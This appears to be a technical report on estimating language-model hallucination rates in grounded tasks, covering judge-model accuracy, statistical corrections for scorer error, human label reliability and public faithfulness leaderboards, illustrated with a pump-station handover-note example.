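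The same study ran two judge models on the 2,700 responses. It compared the methods by how often each one ranked a random faulty response as worse than a random correct one, where guessing gives 0.5. Matching scored 0.640, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.843. Averaging the matching score with either judge's score did slightly worse than using that judge alone.

### Using matching and a judge together

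Averaging is a poor way to combine two scorers that find different errors. If matching finds "8.6 psi" and the judge misses it, the average may still be good enough for the note to pass. As one alternative, Răduță and colleagues suggest acting when either score crosses its own threshold. For the handover note, matching would check the values, a judge would check everything else, and a person would read any note that either one flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

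When code and a language model disagree about a check, the code's result should not automatically be accepted. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI telephone agents, compared the two methods on 744 checks, each with a stated value and tolerance. A review of their disagreements found that the model was right in seven cases and the code in eight. The code's mistakes all came from interpreting spoken language, while the model missed evidence or contradicted itself. Checking a written note with prescribed wording avoids most of the difficulty the code had.

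The station could run the same checks on every live note as well as in testing, but it would then have to decide what to do with a note that fails. *VERITYGATE* deletes each failed claim and delivers the rest, and with GPT-4o-mini this left nothing in 24.7% of cases. In a handover note, deleting "P-205 is ready for use" would replace a contradiction with an omission, and the shift still wouldn't know that the standby pump is out of action. It would be safer to withhold the whole note and give the shift the program's record.

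## How much error do the scorers themselves add?

Suppose the pump station's judge model reads 1,000 handover notes and flags 50 of them as containing a material error. This 5% reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the mistakes in the notes. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty notes that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct notes that it passes. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.97, a batch with 26 faulty notes gives this result:

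| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Correct notes | 29 | 945 | 974 |
| All notes | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge flags notes at almost twice the true error rate of 2.6%, and more than half of the notes it flags are correct. Overall accuracy would hide this because the judge is right about 966 of the 1,000 notes, although a judge that passed every note would be right about 974.

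GPT-5 mini made a similar mix of mistakes in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which compared its verdicts on 1,853 answers to factual questions with human labels. The two agreed on 95.3% of the answers. GPT-5 mini missed only 0.46% of the wrong answers, but it rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. Nearly half of the answers in that test were wrong, so these false alarms had little effect on the total share flagged as wrong. If only 1% of the answers had been wrong, GPT-5 mini would have flagged about 9.4% of them all.

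### FaithBench and its hard cases

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from summaries that are difficult to score. They took summaries by ten models from Vectara's public ranking, ran five detectors on them, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, and kept the passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed on most often. After cleaning, the set had 75 passages with ten summaries each. Two or three annotators read each summary, and most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection.

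The annotators marked suspicious words as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". Benign hallucinations are those that common knowledge supports, and unwanted ones are all other clear hallucinations. "Questionable" covers cases where the answer may depend on whom one asks. Each summary then took the worst label that any part of it had received. The hallucination rate depends heavily on which labels count:

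| Labels counted as hallucination | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| Unwanted, questionable | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Unwanted, questionable, benign | 66.7% | 82.7% |

Claude falls from joint third to seventh of the ten models when benign hallucinations count. A scorer whose definition of hallucination differs from the assessor's will therefore seem to make mistakes even when it applies its own definition perfectly. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found this in answers to general questions, where most errors by automatic labellers that accepted only what a reference answer supported came from rejecting correct additions. The strict definition is right for handover notes, but the judge's instructions still have to state which additions and omissions count as material.

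Bao and colleagues scored the detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 50%. The best method, which splits the summary into claims and has GPT-4o check them, scored 62.3%. GPT-4o scored 56.2% when it judged whole summaries with simple instructions. For most detectors, the most common mistake was failing to flag an unwanted hallucination.

These scores are low partly because the selection removed the passages on which detectors agreed, and detectors usually agree on easy cases. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran GPT-4o with the same instructions on several datasets. Its balanced accuracy was 85.1% on RAGTruth's news summaries and 81.6% on summaries of meetings, but only 62.5% on FaithBench. The assessor can't take a scorer's sensitivity and specificity from any of these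 datasets, because both depend on how hard the notes are to check.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues also improved a judge's accuracy on FaithBench with FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked and explained the hallucinations. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries, so the judge could see nine while scoring the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples.

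| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The 84.0% covers only the unwanted and consistent summaries, so it leaves out 151 cases where the right verdict is less clear. Additional examples mainly helped the judge find more hallucinations, but they also led to slightly more false alarms. A majority vote among several judges did no better than o3-mini alone.

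At the pump station, this method would suit the fault-finding set. The model writes new notes on the same invented records after every change to its instructions, so an assessor could show the judge the marked-up notes from earlier rounds. Acceptance records are new each time, so no marked-up notes exist for them. The false alarms would also be a serious problem in acceptance testing. If 1% of notes were faulty and the judge performed as it did on FaithBench, it would flag about 14% of all notes. Ordinary handover notes should be easier to judge, but the station would have to measure how much easier.

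### How reliable are human labels?

Sensitivity and specificity are usually measured against human labels, which can also be wrong. Bao and colleagues report agreement between annotators on the alpha scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.749 for telling unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries. It fell to 0.679 with "benign" as a third category, and to 0.582 with "questionable" as the third category and benign cases counted as consistent. These scores were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

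Chen and colleagues at Amazon trained 18 annotators in two rounds, with feedback on their mistakes, to check answers against long source texts. A single annotator was still right only about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six labels for each sentence. A ten-field pump record is far easier to check than those texts, which average 9,300 characters, but when the target error rate is 1%, even good human scorers can distort the result. If 1% of notes are faulty and a person wrongly rejects 1% of the correct ones, the measured error rate is about double the true one.

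People agree more when researchers plant the errors. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators compared original texts with edited versions and reached a kappa of 0.83 in English and 0.74 in Hindi. Seeing the original makes the change easier to find, so these figures do not apply to errors that a model makes by itself.

Planted errors can also make automatic scorers look more accurate than they are. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 of 0.996 on a test set whose errors a model had written on request, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two sets of natural errors. The assessor can use planted errors to check that the judge works at all, but should measure the judge's sensitivity on notes that the station's model actually got wrong.

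Checking one model's verdicts against another's is also misleading. When Chen and colleagues scored a judge model, its F1 was 0.93 against labels from another judge model but 0.69 against human labels. The two models probably made many of the same mistakes, which counted as correct answers.

Published test sets have other defects that can affect an assessor's results. *FaithLens* (2025) cites a re-examination of two large collections in which 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. *PARALLAX* (2026) attributes much of the reported progress in hallucination detection to the way researchers built the tests. None of the methods it tested on RAGTruth did much better than guessing, although the judge models that Răduță and colleagues ran on the same test set did far better.

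### Averaging Bias

Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to average rather than apply the strict rule. They used four collections of labelled summaries and had five open models judge each sentence separately. For each summary, they took the average of the sentence verdicts and the lowest verdict, which represents the strict rule, and measured how closely each tracked the human labels.

The average tracked the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five judges on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. With Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, the correlation on the largest collection was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict rule.

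A judge that makes many mistakes could produce this pattern even if people applied the strict rule, because one false alarm changes the lowest verdict but only slightly lowers the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the judges could make before this became a plausible explanation, and all five judges made fewer than that on a hand-labelled sample. However, they assumed that a judge misses errors as often as it raises false alarms, and real judges often make one kind of mistake more than the other.

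Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In each collection, they reread up to 25 summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence.

| Collection | Share of human-approved summaries with a sentence flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
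| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The counts are small, and the researchers did the rereading themselves, but the original annotators clearly missed quite a few errors. Even people who labelled one sentence at a time missed some. In one case, the summary gave Resolution 21-0386 as Resolution 20-0386, but the sentence counted as faithful because the rest of it was right. A scorer who reads a handover note for its general sense could overlook a wrong pump number in the same way.

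These mistakes also affect which scorer developers choose. Developers often pick the one that agrees best with human labels, so if the labels are lenient, they will tend to pick a lenient scorer. The station's human scorers should therefore fill in the coding sheet fact by fact, and the assessor should derive the note's verdict from the sheet.

### Reviewing disagreements

Atasoy and colleagues had people review cases in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. They covered all 41 such cases among the 235 summaries in the QAGS-C dataset and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Two reviewers gave the same verdict in 87.8% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. When the models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval.

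| | Accuracy by original labels | Accuracy by revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

The SummEval figures assume that the 142 cases nobody reviewed would have turned out like the 100 that people did review.

The original labels probably contained many mistakes, but the size of the improvement is doubtful. The reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and a well-written reason can be persuasive even when it is wrong. If the reviewers could not agree, a majority vote settled the case, and each model had one of the five votes. Nobody reviewed cases in which both models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes they shared still count as correct. At the pump station, human scorers should record their own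 verdict before they see the judge's, and also read some notes that raised no disagreement.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If the assessor knows the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, it is possible to work back from the flagged rate to the true error rate. Let *t* be the true error rate and *f* the flagged rate. Flags come from faulty notes that the scorer catches and from correct notes that it wrongly rejects:

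*f = t · sensitivity + (1 − t) · (1 − specificity)*

Solving for *t* gives:

*t = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa.

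For the 50 flagged notes, the correction gives (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. The result is very sensitive to the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true error rate, with 5% flagged and sensitivity 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.98 | 3.8% |
| 0.97 | 2.6% |
| 0.96 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.95, the judge would flag 5% of notes even if all of them were correct. If 1% were faulty, it would flag 5.75% on average, but in a batch of 1,000 notes chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.75 points, so a flagged rate of 5% doesn't prove that every note is correct. A scorer therefore can't measure rare errors if its false alarms are as common as the errors, unless the assessor knows the false alarm rate very precisely. At a specificity below 0.95, the formula gives a negative error rate in this example, which usually means that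 the estimated specificity is too low or that the flagged rate is low by chance.

Sensitivity matters less here. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.60 raises the estimate from 2.6% to 3.5%.

### Uncertainty in the scorer's accuracy

In practice, the assessor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from notes that people have checked. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. With *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity, *n* automatically scored notes, *a* human-checked faulty notes and *b* human-checked correct notes, it is approximately:

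*[ f(1 − f)/n + t² · Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − t)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/b ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²*

Multiplying the square root of this by 1.96 gives the distance from the estimate to either end of a 95% confidence interval. Lee and colleagues make small adjustments for samples with few cases, but the following figures don't include them.

If the judge's accuracy were known exactly, 1,000 scored notes would put the true error rate between about 0.8% and 4.4%. If its accuracy is instead estimated from 50 faulty notes, of which it flagged 40, and 200 correct ones, of which it passed 194, the interval widens to between 0% and about 6.1%. Scoring a million more notes would lower the upper end only to about 5.6%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity.

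The assessor should therefore spend most of the human effort on correct notes. The station needs about one faulty note for every seven correct ones, according to Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work.

In their simulations, intervals based on raw verdicts almost never contained the true score, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But correcting a judge's scores isn't always better than using the human checks alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the human checks alone, though one was on an easier test. Their formula requires a very accurate judge when errors are rare. At a true error rate of 1%, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of just over 99% each before the correction beats human checking, even with unlimited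 automatic scores.

### Combining human checks with automatic scores

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human checks more efficiently. People check a random sample of notes, and the judge scores both that sample and many other notes. The assessor then takes the rate at which the judge flagged the other notes and subtracts the judge's average overcount in the checked sample. The method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

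Suppose people check 200 notes and find that 5 are faulty, or 2.5%. The judge flags 14 of the same notes, or 7%, so it overcounts by 4.5 percentage points. If it then flags 5% of another 1,000 notes, subtracting the overcount gives an estimated error rate of 0.5%.

That estimate relies heavily on the judge. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and moves it by only a fraction *λ* of the difference between the two flagged rates:

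*t = human error rate + λ · (flagged rate in the large batch − flagged rate in the checked sample)*

The judge flagged a larger share of the checked sample (7%) than of the large batch (5%), so the sample probably also had a higher error rate, and the estimate should be lower than 2.5%. With *λ* = 0.34, it is 2.5% + 0.34 · (5% − 7%), or about 1.8%. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The best value depends on how well the judge's flags predict real errors.

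Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and derived a variance for each. For a true error rate of 2.6%, the judge from the first example, 200 randomly chosen notes checked by people and 1,000 scored only by the judge, their formulas give roughly these margins:

| Method | 95% margin around the estimate |
|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±3.7 points |
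| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±2.9 points |
| Human checks alone | ±2.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best *λ* | ±1.9 points |

When errors are this rare, two of the methods are worse than ignoring the judge, and the best one is only slightly better than human checks. The gain would be larger with a judge that raised fewer false alarms.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the checked notes to be a random sample of the same kind of notes as the unchecked ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most such methods for AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. An assessor who checks extra notes because the first few looked suspicious needs a method that accounts for that choice.

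### Reusing a scorer's measured accuracy

Lee and colleagues show one advantage of the correction by sensitivity and specificity: it still works when the human-checked notes contain a different share of errors from the notes under test. The station could therefore measure the judge's accuracy on a set with many faulty notes and apply the result to a year with few. This works only if the judge catches the same share of faulty notes in both sets and passes the same share of correct ones.

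That condition can fail when the model that writes the notes changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and calculated sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model. This figure is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Gemma 4 31B, one of the judges, scored 0.64 and 0.67 on the two models' answers in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. In one subject, reusing a single measurement for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

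The low score also makes the correction unstable, because the formula divides by it. A score of 0.18 magnifies any error in the assumed sensitivity or specificity more than fivefold, compared with 1.3 times for the score of 0.77 in the handover example. Fiedler recommends measuring this score for each model and reporting it with its uncertainty before trusting a corrected comparison. The pump station should likewise measure its judge again after replacing the model or substantially changing its instructions.

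### Checking the 1,000 notes

When errors are as rare as those in the handover notes, the judge is more useful for choosing what people read than for giving the final verdict. In the first example, people could read all 50 flagged notes and a random 200 of the 950 that the judge passed. Suppose they find 21 faulty notes among the 50 and one among the 200. Each faulty note in the random sample represents 950/200 = 4.75 notes, so the estimated error rate is (21 + 4.75) / 1,000, or about 2.6%.

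This takes 250 human checks, about 21 hours at five minutes each, and gives a margin of roughly ±1.3 points. Reading 250 randomly chosen notes would give about ±2.0 points. False alarms by the judge no longer affect the estimate, because a person has read every flagged note. If the test oversamples difficult shifts, the assessor should draw the passed notes separately from each stratum and weight the results as before.

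The estimate still depends on the people who read the notes. A second person can quickly rule out false alarms by comparing each reported error with the record. Missed errors are harder to deal with, and in the sample of passed notes, one missed error changes the result by almost half a percentage point. Two people should therefore read those 200 notes independently, which adds about 17 hours. If each finds errors that the other missed, there are probably more that neither found.

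## How often do current models misstate text they are given, and when?

Two public rankings measure how well models stick to supplied text, and their error rates differ widely. In November 2025, the best model on Vectara's leaderboard hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries. In December 2025, the best model on Google's FACTS Grounding test failed on 25.8% of requests. Gemini 3 Pro, then new, ranked fourth of 15 models on Google's test but outside the top 25 on Vectara's.

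### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's first leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and by 2025 the leading models' scores were too close for it to distinguish between them. The November 2025 version has 7,731 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software directory's page about the project, lists their lengths as 50 to 24,000 words. Vectara classes 3,792 of the articles as simple and 3,939 as complex. The simple articles include a first-person account of panic attacks, and the complex ones include a chip manual's explanation of how the voltages on sixteen pins determine how a device starts up.

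The prompt tells each model to summarise the article using only the information in it, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. The summary must keep the article's tone and stay within 20% of its length. If a model cannot summarise the text, it must reply with a set sentence saying so. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM, Vectara's detector, scores below 0.5.

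Refusals don't count towards this rate, but Vectara's chart of the top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. A model that refused the hardest 5% could still rank above one that attempted them all.

At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These five are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their makers have since released newer models, and Vectara was still updating the ranking in May 2026.

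Vectara sells both the detector it uses for scoring and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and its launch post advertises both. The rates may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them because the articles are private and the free version of HHEM may give different results from the commercial one. The launch post gives no sensitivity or specificity for the detector. If its specificity were 0.97, like that of the judge in the pump station example, a model that made no errors would still show a rate of 3%, and almost all of Flash-Lite's 3.3% could be false alarms.

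### FACTS Grounding

Google's test requires longer and more varied answers. People wrote each request for a document of up to 32,000 tokens from a field such as finance, medicine or law (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). The model may have to answer a question, summarise the document or rewrite it, using only the document. In one case the document is about robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how they work and what will happen to the people who do the job now. The writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or creativity.

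There are 860 public and 859 private examples, according to *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways*. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, keeps the private ones and runs the tests. Version 2, from December 2025, has the same requests as the first version but new judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The scoring has three steps:

1. Each judge decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole response.
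2. The judges decide whether the response really answers the request. If a user asks why revenue fell and the model replies only that the company "faced challenges", the response fails even though it is faithful.
3. The score is the share of responses that pass both checks, averaged over the two judges.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The margins of error were about two points, so the other three can't be reliably ranked against each other. OpenAI's o4-mini was last with 29.3%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

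These scores say less about the models than they seem to, because the judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The percentages they publish imply these counts:

| Judge | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 33 of 68 (49%) | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 46 of 68 (68%) | 72% |
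| A judge that passes everything | 252 of 252 (100%) | 0 of 68 (0%) | 79% |

On average, the two judges pass 78% of faithful responses. A model that never misstated anything would therefore score about 78% if the judges treated its responses like those in the sample. GPT-5.2's score of 76% is close to that, so the model probably misstates its source in far fewer than 24% of responses.

Correcting for the judges' sensitivity and specificity turns Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.8% failure rate into an error rate of about 10%, but it gives OpenAI's o3 an impossible error rate of over 100%. This happens because the judges rejected 63.8% of o3's responses, although they flag only 58% of unfaithful ones. Either they detect o3's errors more easily than most, or many of its responses failed for not answering the request. In both cases, the corrected figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also unsafe to use.

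### Why the rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Vectara asks for a short summary and doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can do well by writing little and staying close to the article's wording. Google's FACTS Grounding requires a full answer and fails evasive ones. A model that explains and connects things may therefore score higher on FACTS Grounding but lower on Vectara's test, where the instructions forbid any inference. A fuller answer also contains more claims, any of which can make it fail, and this may be one reason failures are much more common on FACTS Grounding.

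The scorers also differ, since HHEM is a model trained to detect hallucinations, while the FACTS judges are general models given instructions. Judge models tend to favour their own output, so Cheng and colleagues use two. Even so, the top four models in December 2025 were the two judges, GPT-5 and a Gemini model, and two other Gemini models. Favouritism towards models from the same company can't fully explain this ranking, because GPT-5.1 and o3 come from the same company as GPT-5 and scored only 50.0% and 36.2%.

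Nobody can tell from the published scores how much each difference contributes. Running the same responses through both scorers would at least separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of the task.

### What raises the rate

Even if neither ranking gives an error rate for the pump station, the conditions that make errors more common may apply there too. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

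| Possible cause | At the pump station | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | a record with thirty facts instead of ten | experiments on copying, observation for summaries |
| Technical density | tags and pressures instead of plain prose | observation only |
| Conflict with training | an unusually low pressure limit | experiments with well-known facts |
| False premise | an operator's remark that P-205 is back in service | tests before and after a false claim |
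| Inference | a request to predict when the filter will block again | experiment |
| Extended reasoning | switching on the model's thinking mode | experiments with mixed results |

Vectara divided its articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates tended to rise with length. This doesn't prove that models read long texts less accurately, because longer articles also allow longer summaries, which have more claims that can go wrong. The prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article, so a 500-word article allows 100 words and a 20,000-word article allows 4,000. The copying test by Haque and colleagues is better evidence that models do read long texts less accurately, because accuracy there fell faster than compounding errors could explain.

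Splitting a long text into parts and summarising them separately can introduce new errors. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tried this with GPT-4.1 on a guide to cutting vegetables. The guide recommends pieces of two to three inches for cooking and allows longer ones for eating raw. The combined summary gave two to three inches for everything. Dropping a condition like this could be dangerous in a maintenance instruction.

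The effect of technical density is harder to isolate. Vectara found higher error rates on complex articles than on simple ones for every model it charted, but a chip manual differs from a personal essay in vocabulary, sentence structure and number of figures. The detector may also make more mistakes on complex text. Results on structured data are mixed. When Yuan and Zhang had models describe tables from scientific papers, every method scored between 98% and 100% on AlignScore, a trained measure of how well one text supports another. But in RAGTruth, the overviews written from structured records had the most hallucinations. The RAGTruth models were older, and human annotators checked their work, whereas an automatic score may miss a wrong digit. The pump station's records could be easier or harder to restate than prose, and finding out would require testing models on them.

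In an experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, models often answered from memory when the input misstated a well-known fact. This is the main evidence that models misstate text that conflicts with their training. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models contradict or go beyond a supplied passage even in ordinary reading tests, but it did not vary how far the passage conflicted with what the models had learned. Models might also "correct" a supplied pressure limit that is merely unusual, but this is still conjecture.

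A false premise in the user's question can make a model invent a source fact. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, last updated August 2026) asked models 204 questions about a figure that was not in the document, and the right response was to say so. GPT-5.5 resisted the false premise in 98.1% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6%, GLM-5.1 in 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, which may have given it an advantage.

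These scores measure how often each model accepts a false premise, but not how much the premise adds to its normal error rate. Perez's test of small models comes closer to measuring that increase, because some of them described a brief correctly and then abandoned that description once the user contradicted it. The pump station's monitoring program uses no leading questions, so this risk arises there only if the record includes operators' remarks.

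### Reporting, inferring and reasoning

*HalluWorld* (2026) separates reading from inference by asking models about artificial worlds whose rules and contents are fully known. Some questions ask what the supplied description contains. Others ask what would happen next, which the model has to work out. The researchers ran two Claude models with and without extended thinking:

| Model and question | Errors without thinking | Errors with thinking |
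|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, what is there | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Opus 4.6, what is there | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, what would follow | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, what would follow | 20.1% | 25.2% |

When models answered without thinking, they made errors five to seven times as often on tasks that required inference as on tasks that did not. For the handover note, this is a strong reason to have the program do any calculation or prediction and leave only the wording to the model. Asking the model to "add anything the next shift should expect" would require it to infer.

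Thinking roughly halved reading errors but made inference worse. The researchers suspect that inference got worse because a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more opportunities to invent a plausible intermediate step, but they did not test that explanation.

Results for summaries are less clear. Yuan and Zhang varied the amount of reasoning GPT-5 did before summarising how-to guides, scientific papers and tables. As it increased, AlignScore fell on all three, and the entailment measure SummaC fell more gently. Similarity to the reference summaries hardly changed. The experiment changed only one setting, so the extra reasoning did cause the lower scores. Whether the summaries really contained more errors depends on the two measures, and a second experiment gives reason to doubt them. In this one, Yuan and Zhang set three thinking budgets for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where a higher score is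 better:

| Thinking budget | News, AlignScore | Papers, AlignScore | Papers, SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 256 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

On scientific papers, the largest budget gave the worst result on one measure and the best on the other. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 documents, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

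Yuan and Zhang also found that GPT-5 was the most faithful system in their main comparison. Human raters gave its summaries 4.42 for faithfulness, compared with 3.98 for the lowest-rated of the four set-ups based on GPT-4.1. A judge model rated all five systems between 4.96 and 4.99, so its scores did not show this difference. A reasoning model can therefore be more faithful than an older model without reasoning, even if less reasoning would make it more faithful still.

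Vectara's results don't establish that reasoning causes hallucination, because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite differ in size, training and style as well as in how much they reason. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* compared 37 models, probably in late 2025, and ranked GPT-5 in thinking mode first for controlling hallucinations, though the report's score also covers factual errors unrelated to any supplied text. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of reasoning on hallucination as unsettled. It cites evidence that training a model on examples and then with reinforcement learning can reduce hallucinations, while either stage alone tends to add them.

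Perez's test also used supplied figures, and thinking mode barely changed the share of correct claims. The pump station's assessor can check whether thinking mode affects one model's accuracy by running the same few hundred records with it on and off.

### Rates that measure memory

Many widely quoted hallucination rates come from tests in which the model receives no source text. AA-Omniscience, run by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in six fields. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about things that do not exist, and reasoning models hallucinated more often on it than other models did. These tests provide little evidence of how accurately models restate a record, because a model that has never heard of pump P-204 can still copy its pressure correctly from the record.

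Cheng and colleagues tested the same models on documents, on memory and with a search engine. These are their accuracy scores from December 2025:

| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |
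| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

The three columns use different questions and scoring, so a difference between two columns doesn't mean that one task is easier. But the order of the models changes a lot from column to column. o3 beats Claude 4.5 Opus by 26.5 points on memory and loses to it by 25.9 on supplied documents. Using a recall test to choose a model for the handover note could therefore lead to the wrong choice.

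The memory scores are also low because the researchers kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly. A low score does not mean that the rest of the answers were false. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the questions, so only about 16% of its responses were wrong. Declining is sensible when a model doesn't know something, but a handover note that left out the pressure for that reason would be no use to the incoming shift.

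### Search summaries

Products that search the web before answering can also fail by finding the wrong source. The most widely seen of these is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which Google says reach more than two billion people. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

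| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, directly or in broader terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. |
| Not addressed by the cited pages | 7.0% | Tickets for Coachella are available on AXS, a site that no cited page mentions. |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the source describes a loop around it. |
| Supported by one page and contradicted by another | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, which one page confirms and another puts in 2023. |

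About one claim in nine therefore lacked proper support. Overviews contained an average of 13 claims, of which 1.4 were unsupported. Overviews tended to cite more credible sites than the ordinary results on the same page, but credible sources did not make the claims much more faithful.

Some of the 7.0% counted as unsupported may reflect sources the researchers left out rather than errors by Google. They excluded social media pages, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone accounted for about 13% of citations. A claim taken from a video would therefore count as unsupported if no other cited page mentioned it. The 1.4% with conflicting sources aren't clearly misstatements either, since the overview agreed with one of the sources. The 2.7% that were direct contradictions are the closest match to a handover note that misstates the record.

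Grok may also have accepted some unsupported claims. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, including 40 where it had found support, and considered two of those 40 too generous. If both claims were unsupported, the overall share of unsupported claims would be about 15%, though two cases are too few for a reliable correction. Just over half of the searches concerned sport, so they were far from typical of safety-relevant work.

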